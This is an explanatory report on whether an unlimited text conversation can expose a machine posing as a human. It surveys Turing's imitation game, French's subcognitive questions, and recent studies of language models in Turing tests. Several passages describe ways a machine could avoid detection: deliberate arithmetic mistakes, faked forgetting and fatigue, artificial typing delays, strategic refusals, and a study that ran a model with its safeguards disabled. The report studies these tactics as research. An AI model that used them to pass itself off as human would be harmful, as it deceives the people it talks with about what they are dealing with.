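# Whether a text conversation of unlimited length can tell a human from a machine

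## The Turing test and what it means to ask questions of any length

The Turing test is a test of whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. A judge exchanges typed messages with partners in another room, at least one of whom may be a machine, and then has to say who is human. Alan Turing, a British mathematician who helped found computer science, proposed it in 1950. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that these models now pass versions of the test lasting five or fifteen minutes.

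Experimenters chose those time limits. In principle, a judge could talk to the hidden partners for a month, or paste in a whole novel and ask what is wrong with the ninth chapter. Would such a judge always identify the machine eventually, or could a capable enough machine keep up the imitation however long the conversation lasted? People who disagree about this often have different tests in mind, so this section begins with the rules.

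### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game played by a man, a woman and a judge, with no machine involved. Turing called the judge the "interrogator", as do many later studies. The judge sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them questions to work out which is the woman. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly, so if asked how long his hair is, he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Protesting that she is the real woman gains her nothing, because the man can type the same thing.

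Turing then put a machine in the man's place. His criterion was whether the judge would go wrong as often as before. Some readers have concluded that the machine must impersonate a woman, but later in Turing's paper a man takes the other part. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, an annotated collection of Turing's papers, also thinks it unlikely that Turing meant the machine to impersonate a woman. On Copeland's reading, the man-and-woman game gives the error rate against which to score the machine. Writers now call the human who plays alongside the machine the foil, or confederate, and call either hidden party a witness.

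The judge and the witnesses communicate by teleprinter, or through a go-between who repeats the questions and answers. This hides looks and tone of voice but allows nearly everything that people can put into words. Turing's specimen questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34957 and 70764, and a chess move. The answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong, giving 105621 instead of 105721. Turing does not point out the error, though he explains later in the paper that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. Witnesses may boast about their strength or charm as much as they like, but the judge may not demand a demonstration.

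These rules set no time limit. The five minutes that so many experiments allow come from a separate passage, in which Turing predicted how well computers would play in about fifty years. He believed that computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) would leave an average judge with at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questioning. Copeland notes that some commentators have misreported this as a prediction that computers would fool the judge 70 per cent of the time. The actual forecast is modest, since it describes a machine that still loses most of its games to an average judge in a short conversation. Turing's criterion is more demanding and more open. It sets no duration or number of questions, and the computers he asked about were "imaginable" ones, with whatever storage and speed the game might need.

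### "No questions barred"

Turing returned to the test in a BBC radio discussion, broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, with the mathematician Max Newman, who had brought him to Manchester, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who led the conversation. In the typescript, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), the speakers discuss a test with noticeably different rules.

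A jury replaces the single judge, and its members question one witness at a time. They "should not be expert about machines", and the machine passes only if a considerable proportion of them believe the pretence. Each jury has to judge many times, and sometimes the witness really is a man, so jurors can't just answer "machine" every time without thinking. Braithwaite asked whether the questions had to be sums or whether he could ask the machine what it had eaten for breakfast. Turing replied that jurors could say anything, even if it wasn't a question. For example, a juror could accuse the witness of only pretending to be a man, as a barrister might in court. The machine may delay its answers or make spelling mistakes.

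Newman said he would like to be there and perhaps set some of the questions, but supposed that it would be a long time off "if the machine is to stand any chance with no questions barred?" Turing answered, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say," which would be 2052 at the earliest. The script Copeland prints had not been checked against the broadcast, according to its cover note, and Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that all four speakers departed from the original script, Turing most of all. But she quotes "no questions barred" and "at least 100 years" in the same words, so the wording of this exchange seems reliable.

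It is harder to know how much to conclude from Turing's answer. Copeland takes the hundred years as a forecast of a greater success than the one in the 1950 paper, with jurors going wrong as often as they would in the man-and-woman game. That reading is reasonable, though Turing's one-line answer gave no error rate. But Newman's phrase is about what a judge may ask, and neither man mentioned how long the questioning might last.

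### One witness or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test in which the judge talks to one human and one machine, knows there is one of each, and says which is the human. His 1952 version is a two-party test in which the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human. Researchers use both, and scores from the two measure different things.

The result of a two-party test depends a good deal on how suspicious the judge is initially. Copeland cites the Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this kind, where in January 2000 the judges mistook humans for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a human. In ten interviews with either real people or Parry, an early program that simulated a paranoid patient, the judges made five mistakes, four of them by taking a person for the program. Copeland suspects that the judges were determined not to be fooled. Such wariness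 lowers a machine's score, and a judge inclined to think everyone is human would raise it. A two-party score therefore means little unless we know how real people did under the same judges. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a five-minute two-party test in which judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, and took actual humans for humans only 67% of the time.

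The three-party form removes this problem, because a judge who has to choose between two witnesses cannot call both of them machines. It also lets the judge compare the machine's answers with a real person's, whereas a judge with one witness has only a general idea of how people talk. Jones and Bergen, in the 2026 paper, therefore expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine. They also conclude that a machine that judges pick as the human half the time in this test is indistinguishable from a human, though this applies only to those judges and the time they had.

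Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, attaches less importance to the format. Shieber sees the human partner and the forced choice as ways to make the judge consider the verdict carefully, and thinks the important question is whether the machine's verbal behaviour reaches a human level. That seems right as an account of the test's purpose. But the format matters in practice when the conversation is very long, because a three-party test needs a human partner who is willing to sit through all of it.

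### Keeping score

Studies report the results of three-party tests as either the machine's win rate or judge accuracy. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human, and judge accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the real human. If judges play 100 games and pick the machine in 30, the win rate is 30% and judge accuracy is 70%. The two always add up to 100%, and both would be about 50% if judges guessed at random.

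Turing forecast a win rate of at least 30% after five minutes. His criterion compares the machine's win rate with how often judges go wrong when a man imitates a woman, so the rate needed to pass isn't fixed. A machine with a 30% win rate meets the criterion if judges go wrong 30% of the time with the man, but not if they go wrong 45% of the time. Modern experimenters usually skip the man-and-woman game and test whether the machine's win rate is below 50%.

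A machine with a win rate far above 50% fools its judges but can still be told apart from a person. If judges picked the machine as the human in 90 games out of 100, something about it would be drawing their votes, and anyone who knew of the pattern could reverse each verdict and be right 90% of the time.

A single verdict is weak evidence, since a guesser is right half the time. Ten correct verdicts in a row are better evidence, because a guesser would get them only about once in a thousand attempts (1 in 1,024). Shieber therefore stresses that Turing conceived of the test statistically. More evidence can come from playing more games or from making each game longer, and the two methods can give different results. A judge might do no better than chance over a thousand five-minute games and still catch the same machine in a single game that lasted a week.

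### The four limits

Asking questions of "any length" could mean relaxing any of several limits on a conversation, and relaxing each one gives quite a different test. In the games described in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), players could type at most 300 characters in a message, had to send one message at a time, and had to stop after five minutes. The median conversation had eight messages, or about four questions to each witness.

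The length of a single question limits what material the judge can bring in. A 300-character question can hold a riddle or a remark about the weather. Without a cap, the judge can send a contract, a diary or 400 pages of fiction and ask about any detail of it. A human respondent may need days to read that much, so the machine would have to delay its answer for a believable time.

The number of messages also matters, because the judge can base each new question on the last answer. A judge who puts a thousand questions in one message has to write them all before reading any reply. A judge with unlimited messages can also send a long text in pieces, so a cap on message length matters most when the number of messages is small.

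Total time also limits the number of questions, since people need time to read and type. But time would matter even if the number of questions were fixed. Over several weeks, the judge could return to something the witness had let slip ten days earlier, or see whether the witness's opinions had changed the way people's do.

Turing let the judge ask about any subject, though not demand practical demonstrations. An earlier version of the test, from 1948, was confined to chess, so a judge could not have asked about anything else, however long the test lasted.

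In this report, an unbounded test has no limit on the length of a question, the number of questions or the total time. Every actual test is still finite, because the judge has to stop at some point to give a verdict. But no one fixes that point beforehand, so whoever builds the machine cannot prepare it for a known number of messages.

### Who "can distinguish"?

Saying that a judge "can" tell human from machine may mean that an ordinary judge will. This is a claim about how people behave, which experiments can test with conversations as long as people will tolerate. Turing's forecast about the average interrogator and his jury of non-experts both concern this sense of "can".

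The claim that a text conversation can tell a human from a machine may instead mean that some possible judge could do so. Some line of questioning would then expose the machine, whether or not most people would think of it. The judge might be a specialist in how such machines fail, or might itself be a program. One judge with one reliable method is enough to establish the claim, so it could be true even if the machine fooled a thousand other people.

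The most demanding claim is that making the conversation long enough can bring an ideal judge's accuracy as close to 100% as one likes. An ideal judge knows how likely the human and the machine each are to give any particular reply at any point in any conversation, and weighs the replies without error. No actual person is an ideal judge, and the claim leaves open whether "long enough" is an hour or far more than a human lifetime.

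If even an ideal judge must fail, so must everyone else. But ordinary judges may fail when an ideal judge would not. After a million exchanges, an ideal judge might be almost certain while ordinary judges were still guessing. So someone who cites students fooled by a chatbot and someone who cites a theorem about ideal judges may both be correct.

These claims are about whether a conversation can identify a machine, and they do not settle whether a machine thinks. Turing said in the broadcast that his question was not the same as "Do machines think", only near enough for his purpose. Copeland points out that Turing offered a criterion but declined to give a definition, and allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would fail the test. So even if a long conversation could identify every machine, some machines might still think. A machine that nobody could ever identify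 might also not think, at least for philosophers such as Ned Block, who hold that thinking depends on how a system arrives at its answers.

Views on the unbounded test fall roughly into three groups. Some hold that an unlimited conversation would expose the machine, because a judge who keeps asking will eventually notice any difference between its replies and a person's, however slight. Others hold that it need not, because a capable enough machine could keep giving replies that a person might have given for as long as a person could keep replying. Still others think the answer depends on who is judging, what resources the machine has, and which human it has to be mistaken for.

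## The case that a long enough conversation exposes any machine

The French philosopher René Descartes argued in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637) that a machine must sooner or later give itself away in conversation. He asked how anyone could tell that machines that looked and moved like people were not people. He granted that such a machine might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place, and cry out that you were hurting it if you touched it in another. But he thought it could never rearrange its words to reply sensibly to everything people said to it, as even the dullest person can. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he denied animals this ability too.

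Descartes argued that human reason is an all-purpose instrument, while a machine needs a special arrangement of its parts for each thing it does, and nobody could fit enough arrangements into one machine to cover every situation in life. If he is right, a longer conversation must help the judge, because a machine with a fixed stock of responses may get through a short talk by luck, but every further question may need a response it lacks.

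The weak point is the assumption that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each reply. A computer program can compose replies that nobody put into it, and language models now do this on almost any subject. *Beyond the limitations of any imaginable mechanism* (2023) takes its title from the linguist Noam Chomsky's account of Descartes, in which no mechanism could use language creatively. Machines that imitate creative use challenge that account. One could defend it by claiming that machine text will always differ from human text in some vital respect. Anyone who believes that a long conversation must expose the machine needs a claim of this kind, and needs to specify the difference.

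### Questions that only a life can answer

The cognitive scientist Robert French gave the most detailed answer in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), which argues that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass. He compared the test to one that two philosophers devise on a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify the machine as a flyer only if they can never tell the two apart. Helicopters and bats fail, and perhaps only seagulls from that island pass. French thought this strictness made Turing's test a poor test of intelligence, but it is an advantage for someone who only wants to tell humans from machines.

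French's method relies on what he called subcognitive questions, which give a view of the unconscious level of the mind. At that level, he argued, people carry a dense web of strong and weak associations between ideas, built up through experience. His test allows the judge to poll other people beforehand. The judge, the people polled and the human witness all share a culture, and the machine tries to pass as a member of it. French also assumed that no computer in the foreseeable future would fall off a bicycle or taste a strawberry.

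Psychologists can measure some of these associations by timing people. In the lexical decision task, a person sees a string of letters and decides whether it is a word. People recognise "butter" faster just after "bread" than after "dog" or a nonsense string, an effect called associative priming. French's judge gives the task to a sample of people the day before the test, records their average times, and then gives it to both witnesses. The judge concludes that the witness whose times are closer to the sample's is the human. To match the sample, a machine would need to know how strongly people associate each idea with every other, including the steps of baking a cake, which are linked in the order people carry them out.

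Turing's rules would make this probe hard to use. The machine may delay its answers, and priming changes a person's response time by a small fraction of a second, which a go-between or a slow typist would hide. French expected a different objection, that reaction times are too far below the level of intelligence to be a fair subject for questions, so he offered to replace them with questions that look entirely ordinary.

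In the Neologism Rating Game, the judge asks for ratings, from 0 to 10, of how plausible some invented names are. "Flugblogs" might be the name of a Kellogg's breakfast cereal or of big air-filled bags for walking on water. "Flugly" might be the name of a child's teddy bear, an accountant in a film with the comedian W.C. Fields, or a glamorous film star. French explained the ratings by the words that the names sound like. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because "Flug" brings to mind "ugly", "thug" and "ugh", and "blogs" brings to mind "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but as a teddy bear's name it suggests "cuddly", "snugly" and perhaps the Ugly Duckling, and these pleasant associations are stronger. No dictionary lists these words, and although a programmer could store answers for some of them, the supply of possible invented words is practically endless.

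The judge can do the same with everyday words by asking how well dry leaves would serve as hiding places, purses as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or banana splits as medicine. French also suggested asking about jokes, lines of poetry and advertising slogans. He gave so many examples to show that no rule could ban subcognitive questions and allow all others. Any wide-ranging conversation contains them, and Turing's own sample dialogue includes a discussion of a phrase in a Shakespeare sonnet.

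The judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to the sample, then to the two witnesses, and identifies the human as the witness whose answers are closer to the sample's average. "Ask enough of these questions and the computer will become distinguishable," French wrote. He remarked in a note that discussions of the test mostly ignored how long the questioning lasts, and proposed making its length a parameter of the test. He had kept his own lists short to fit Turing's five minutes, although his argument didn't require this.

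Ten years later, French (2000) extended the method to the body in *Peeking behind the screen*. He suggested asking the witnesses to press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and then try to part the other pairs of fingers one at a time. The ring fingers will not separate. A person discovers this in a few seconds, while a machine without hands must either have a theory of hand muscles or have read the answer somewhere. He also asked whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like cold water on the head, a slap on the backside, a mouthful of cold soup, or a foot waking up after being asleep. Everyone he asked chose the foot. French concluded that a judge with enough questions could always identify a computer that had not lived a human life.

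### What people never write down

Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, made a less technical argument for a similar view. In 2002 he bet the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argues that people have bodies, and that perceiving and handling their surroundings shapes their experience as much as thinking does. He adds that emotion is at least as basic as thought and limits what a person can think, and that people reflect on themselves. In his view, a computer has no body, emotions or capacity for self-reflection, so it cannot talk about them convincingly to "a smart judge bent on exposing it".

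Kurzweil expected machines to acquire knowledge by reading scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly by experience, which book learning builds on. Most of what people know about physical, perceptual and emotional life is tacit, he argued, meaning they cannot fully put it into words, so it never gets into books. A machine that had read a whole library would resemble a savant, and a judge would notice the gaps in its knowledge.

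This argument works only if tacit knowledge affects what people write, because the judge sees only text. French's rating games suggest how Kapor might argue that it does. People cannot explain why "Flugly" suits a teddy bear, yet the knowledge affects the rating they give. But if tacit knowledge affects what people write, a machine that reads enough of their writing might pick up those effects. Much of the later dispute is about whether it can.

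Kurzweil (2002), in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, answered that future machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn from dealing with people as well as from reading. But he conceded that a machine would have to invent a life, and that even people find a fictional past harder to defend than a real one. He therefore thought a machine would need to exceed ordinary human intelligence to pass, and he bet that one would.

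### Three weeks with two witnesses

Kurzweil's concession suggests that time gives a judge something besides the chance to ask more questions of the same sort. Suppose a judge has three weeks with two witnesses, a school cook and a machine posing as a bus driver.

On Monday the judge asks both witnesses about their childhoods. The bus driver mentions breaking an arm at nine after falling off a neighbour's shed, and the judge lets the subject drop. On Tuesday the judge teaches them a made-up card game with five rules, one of which reverses the order of play whenever somebody lays a red seven, and they play ten hands by message. On Wednesday each witness rates twenty invented words as names for soup. On Friday the judge is rude to both of them for an hour.

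The following week the judge returns to each of these topics. The judge asks how the bus driver managed at school with an arm in plaster, and which hand the teacher expected a child to write with. The judge also misquotes the earlier story as "your cousin's shed". Both witnesses have to explain the card game as they would to a ten-year-old, then play it again. They rate the soups a second time, in a different order. The judge notes whether either witness is still annoyed about Friday.

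The gaps between sessions give a person time to forget, to practise, and to cool down or nurse a grievance. The machine's invented past also becomes harder to keep consistent as it grows. A witness who makes 200 claims about their life creates 19,900 pairs of claims, any of which might conflict. The cook can check new answers against memories of real events, while the machine can check them only against what it has already said and general knowledge of how such lives go.

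But people are bad at several of these tasks. The cook may move a holiday from one year to another, forget the rule about the red seven, and rate a soup 3 one week and 7 the next. People often let a misquotation pass, or even come to believe it. A computer that keeps the whole transcript can compare every new sentence with every old one, so a judge who only looks for contradictions may well decide that the cook is the machine. An unnatural pattern of lapses, or none at all, would expose the machine. Turing foresaw the simplest version of this problem when he had the machine make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Over three weeks the machine would also have to fake forgetting, losing the dull parts of the card game while remembering the hand that went absurdly wrong.

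The judge therefore needs to know how people forget, learn and hold grudges, as well as how they talk. This is harder to know than a list of soup ratings, and harder still because the cook can reread the chat or write down the rules of the game.

### Is the survey fair?

French's method depends on a survey of human answers that the judge brings to the test and the machine has not seen. Critics object that this is unfair to the machine and far from what Turing had in mind. The objection has force if the test is supposed to measure intelligence, because a brilliant machine could fail for lack of childhood memories of autumn leaves. French agreed, and added that intelligent people from other cultures or with disabilities would fail too. But he pointed out that the judge's only goal here is to find the computer. Unfairness to the machine is no objection to a method used for that purpose.

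The survey creates two difficulties for the judge. First, the machine's builders can also run surveys and train it on millions of human answers. The judge then needs questions that nobody has asked before, and the result depends on whether the machine can extend what it has learned to new cases as people do. Second, if the human witness grew up somewhere else or is simply eccentric, the machine's answers may be closer to the average than theirs. French dealt with this by assuming one shared culture, which would be hard to arrange in a test open to everybody.

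### Finding the answers in text

Peter Turney, a computer scientist at Canada's National Research Council, made the first serious attempt to answer French's questions by machine. *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (Turney, 2001) describes a program that used the search engine AltaVista to look for associations in about 350 million web pages. In its simple form, the program measures the strength of an association by counting the pages on which two terms appear within ten words of each other and dividing by the number of pages that contain one of the terms. Turney allowed himself only one attempt at each question so that he could not adjust the searches until he liked the results.

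"Flugly" was too rare to search for, so Turney looked for any word beginning with "Flu". Such a word appeared near "actress" on 1 of 12,216 relevant pages, near "accountant" on 4 of 21,682, and near "bear" on 421 of 508,833. When he rescaled these ratios to run from 1 to 10, the film star scored 1, the accountant 2 and the teddy bear 10, the order French had predicted. As musical instruments, banana peels scored 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. An informal survey supported these answers.

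Some of this was luck. Turney reported that the film star's score came from a single page, about a milk advertisement in which "Fluid" appeared near "actress". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a middling 5 for smell because the search found no evidence either way. A rejoinder, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* (French and Labiouse, 2001), had the same program and 26 students rate lawyers as various things. The students thought lawyers most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program gave slimeballs its lowest rating, 1.06, just below kangaroos. It also rated John the best of twenty first names for a mother, because it lacked the information that mothers are women.

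The program that made those blunders counted neighbouring words, and a current language model would not make them. French and Labiouse also gave an argument that does not depend on the program's faults. A well-informed judge would try the list of questions on the program beforehand, remove those it answered as people do, and use the rest. They held that the machine has won only when no questions are left. This makes the view easier to test, and it changes the claim that subcognitive questions always work into a prediction that the list will never run out. The method also requires the judge to have a copy of the machine, or one very like it, to practise on.

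French later seemed less sure of the prediction. In 2012, in *Dusting Off the Turing Test*, he repeated the finger experiment and asked whether a computer without a body could ever answer that question "or a million others like it". But he also considered the possibility that advances in collecting and analysing data would produce such a computer. The finger question is now of little use to a judge, because it has been in print since 2000 and the answer may well be in the training data of a language model trained on the web.

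### Do language models share our associations?

Language models learn from text written by people with bodies, which weakens the argument from experience but does not refute it. Early results favoured the models. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) reports that ChatGPT reproduced the human pattern in 10 of 12 experiments from the psychology of language, and a smaller model, Vicuna, in 7.

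*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at the kinds of knowledge that French and Kapor had in mind, comparing how people and models represent about 4,442 words. Models without grounding, meaning sensory contact with the things words stand for, matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on features that involve seeing, touching or acting. Kapor had predicted this gap. A machine with cameras and hands, of the kind Kurzweil expected, might not have it, since the result applies to models without grounding.

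French's game with invented words has a fairly close modern counterpart. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, used two existing experiments in which 60 Italian speakers each answered 50 questions. In one experiment, participants saw a real word such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism) and chose which of two invented words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Chen and colleagues gave the same questions to five language models and measured how often each model's choice agreed with an individual participant's. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

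When the models chose between two invented words, they agreed with people between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time. Only one result, from Minerva, a model trained with Italian as a main language, was reliably better than guessing. When the choices were real words, the other four models beat chance under at least one set of instructions, and the best reached 59.7%. Telling the models to answer as a young native speaker of Italian made no reliable difference.

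One result in the study weakens the support it seems to give French. fastText, a much simpler program that represents a word by the groups of letters it contains, agreed with people 66.3% of the time on the choice between invented words. The test favoured fastText, because the items came from a selection made with it. But fastText learned from text alone, without a body or a childhood, so the lack of a human life cannot be the whole reason the language models did worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little Italian and that they split words into chunks that hide the sounds that matter. Developers could fix either problem. The models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also well over a year old.

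In this study, Chen and colleagues measured how evenly people split on each question, and the average corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29. At that split, two people picked at random agree with each other only about 59% of the time, while a machine that always gave the more popular answer would agree with people about 71% of the time. So if a judge using French's rule picks whichever witness is closer to the average, a machine that has learned the average will be chosen over the real person. The judge should look for individual quirks as well as typical answers, and should be suspicious of a witness with no unusual opinions.

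Asking the same question twice may help a little to expose a machine. Chen and colleagues asked each model every question three times. The models gave the same answer all three times on only 16% to 60% of the items, depending on the model and the instructions. But these were separate runs, while in a single long conversation the machine can look up what it said before.

### What judges notice

In the largest recent study of imitation, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including word association and conversation. In 72,191 tests, 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges then said whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and an earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the method and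 results in detail.

In the word association task, people and models replied to a cue word with one word. In the conversation task, two speakers, each of whom could be a person or a machine, exchanged up to 24 messages, 12 each. The judges saw only a single association or a finished transcript, so they could not follow up on a suspicious answer. The table shows how often the judges were right on the three language tasks; guessing would average 50%.

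| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |

French would have expected word association to be a strong test, because it draws directly on the links between ideas. For human judges it was the weakest of the three. But Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort answers into human and machine. On word association the classifiers did far better than people, even with as few labelled examples as the human judges had received in a separate training exercise. So the associations did differ, but people looking at one word at a time could hardly see it. This supports French's decision to give the judge statistics instead of relying on intuition. The chatbot Blenderbot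 was the hardest system for people to recognise in conversation but the easiest for the classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues found that as conversations went on, judges became slightly more likely to recognise human speakers and slightly less likely to mistake a machine for a person. The pattern was similar in a smaller set of 48-message conversations, where the more advanced models lost some of their ability to pass as human.

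Judges did much better when they could ask the questions. In a live three-party test, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, for 1, 5, 10 or 20 exchanges. Judge accuracy was 100%, even when the human witnesses tried to pass for machines. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to several clues. Judges could ask about age and family, and the model struggled to express human feelings. Some of its refusals identified it as an AI program. It handled technical chemistry more easily than most people can, and the length and timing of its replies gave it away despite artificial delays.

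Very few of these clues depend on whether the machine has lived a human life. A developer can remove the model's refusals, slow its typing and have it show less knowledge of chemistry. Zhang and colleagues tried part of this by repeating the test with LLaMA-3-70B, an open model from Meta, with its safeguards disabled. In 188 trials with 28 participants and up to eight exchanges, the judges no longer achieved perfect accuracy. Their accuracy did improve with the number of exchanges, as this view predicts, but eight exchanges are weak evidence about much longer conversations.

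## The case that a capable machine could imitate a person indefinitely

Even if developers fixed every fault that gave a machine away in those experiments, a judge with unlimited time might always find another. The main argument that a machine could still keep up the imitation indefinitely is that if a computer reproduced whatever produces a person's replies, it would also reproduce the replies, including every joke, hesitation and slip a judge might check for.

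### Copying what produces the replies

Turing gave a small example of such copying. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever, and a lamp lights up in one of its three positions. A short table can list the next position for each position, with the lever on or off. A computer with this table can switch a second lamp on and off exactly as the wheel does the first. Someone in another room who works the lever and watches both lamps could never tell which one the wheel controls, however long they tried.

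Turing called a machine that jumps between separate, definite states a discrete-state machine. He pointed out that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any such machine. If a discrete-state machine played the imitation game against a computer programmed to mimic it, the judge could not tell them apart.

He extended the idea to brains in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Digital Archive's *AMT/B/5*. The computer calculates what the other machine would print and then prints the same thing. If brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. He added that several of the assumptions "can quite reasonably be challenged". Fitted to the unbounded test, they come to four:

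1. A person's typed replies result entirely from physical processes in the person's body and surroundings.
2. A computer can calculate those processes closely enough that, at every point in every conversation, it gives each possible reply with the same probability as the person would.
3. The computer has enough storage and speed, and somebody has supplied the right program and starting data.
4. The judge learns nothing about the witness except the text and its timing.

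If all four are true, a longer conversation does not help the judge. An ideal judge starts with even odds and, after each reply, multiplies them by the probability that the machine would give that reply divided by the probability that the human would. When the two probabilities are equal, this ratio is 1, so the odds stay even however long the conversation lasts. Clever questions don't help either, because the probabilities are equal for every question. A nearly perfect copy would give ratios slightly different from 1, and whether those differences add up over a long conversation is a separate question.

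The second premise requires equal probabilities, which is less demanding than predicting what a particular person will say next. Turing explained the difference with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. Asked for π, it might give 3.14 one time and 3.15 another, and a digital computer could not predict which. But the computer could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent. Turing thought the judge would then find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart.

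Tiny errors would likewise soon make a simulated person say things the original would not have said. These differences would not help the judge identify the machine, because the judge compares it with some other human and never finds out what the original would have said.

A simulation of an adult would have the unwritten knowledge that French and Kapor thought a computer must lack. It would start from the brain of someone who had fallen off bicycles and eaten strawberries, so it would judge "Flugly" as a name for a teddy bear much as other people do. It would need simulated hands to pass French's test with the folded fingers. In a conversation lasting a month, it would also need meals, a bed, and news, since a believable partner has to keep up with events.

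### Where opponents part company

Descartes would have rejected the first premise, because he thought no mechanism could do the work of human reason. The logician Kurt Gödel would have rejected it too. *The Mathematical Objection* (Copeland, 2008) reports that he called the brain a computing machine "connected with a spirit". If Gödel was right, a perfect copy of the brain might still lack something that affects what a person types.

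Some scientists have disputed the second premise. Turing mentioned in his talk that the astronomer Arthur Eddington thought quantum mechanics made it impossible, even in theory, to predict a brain by calculation. The example of π partly answers this objection, since the computer has to match only the probabilities. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose raises a more serious one. In a reply to critics of his book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) denies that computation could explain even the behaviour of a conscious brain. On this view, the physics of the brain includes something that no computer can calculate, so a computer could not match even the probabilities.

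Supporters of the premise appeal to the physical Church–Turing thesis, as Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* does. The thesis holds that a computer could in principle simulate physical processes as precisely as needed. This is a claim about nature, so no mathematical proof can settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also doubts that Turing's remarks are enough to show that a digital machine can always stand in for a continuous one. The doubt seems fair, because Turing's example of a continuous machine, the differential analyser, gives only a few different answers to one question, and anyone can count how often each comes up. There is no such short list of replies in human conversation, and nobody can ask a person the same question twice in exactly the same state of mind.

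Few people reject the third premise in principle, but it is the furthest from being met. Turing compared programming a computer to behave like a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write. Storage, the equivalent of paper, is now the smaller problem. In 1950 Turing cited estimates of the brain's storage from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and the top of that range is about 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. A simulation that followed the chemistry of every cell would need far more, and nobody has recorded the state of a living human brain to start it from.

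If the argument's premises are true, an undetectable machine is possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone has built one or has the resources to. A successful imitator also wouldn't have to work by simulation, since the judge sees only the replies. Turing expected to produce one by teaching a machine much as one teaches a child. Language models are another attempt to imitate people without simulating them, and the simulation argument doesn't guarantee that this approach can produce an undetectable machine.

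### A question of 100,000 words

The simulation argument sets a very high standard, because the machine must match a person's reply to any question. In practice, the human witness cannot answer many of the questions that an unbounded test allows, which makes the person easier to imitate.

Suppose the judge pastes in a 100,000-word novel and asks both witnesses what is wrong with the ninth chapter. At 250 words a minute, a typical adult speed, a person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read the book. Most people would refuse, as the witness in Turing's specimen dialogue does when asked for a sonnet ("Count me out on this one"). Others would skim for half an hour and answer vaguely, and a few might read the whole book over several evenings and by the end have forgotten what happened in chapter two. A machine can get through the novel in seconds, but to pass as human it only has to behave like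 one of these people.

Refusing is the machine's easiest option and gives the judge little evidence. Suppose 80 people in 100 would refuse a request and the machine always does. In a two-party test that starts at even odds, a refusal raises the probability that the witness is the machine to only 56%. If the machine also refuses 80% of the time, the judge learns nothing from a refusal.

The judge can respond by recruiting a more skilled human. A professional editor, paid for the week, would read the novel and send back notes. The machine would then have to edit a novel too, because refusing would look suspicious. This test is much harder, but only because the machine has to imitate a more capable person. It must find the faults an editor would find, miss a few that an editor would miss, and take several days to reply.

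People also need sleep, so a witness who answers promptly day and night for a week is either a machine or more than one person. To pass as one person, the machine has to stop replying at night, become irritable after long sessions, and occasionally say it has had enough. It also has to quit when a person plausibly would, because if the human gives up after nine days and the machine carries on, the judge can tell which is which.

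A machine that imitates a person "indefinitely" has to last longer than any human partner could. Someone who typed 40 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for fifty years, would produce about 350 million words, so the task is enormous but finite.

### Slow and wrong on purpose

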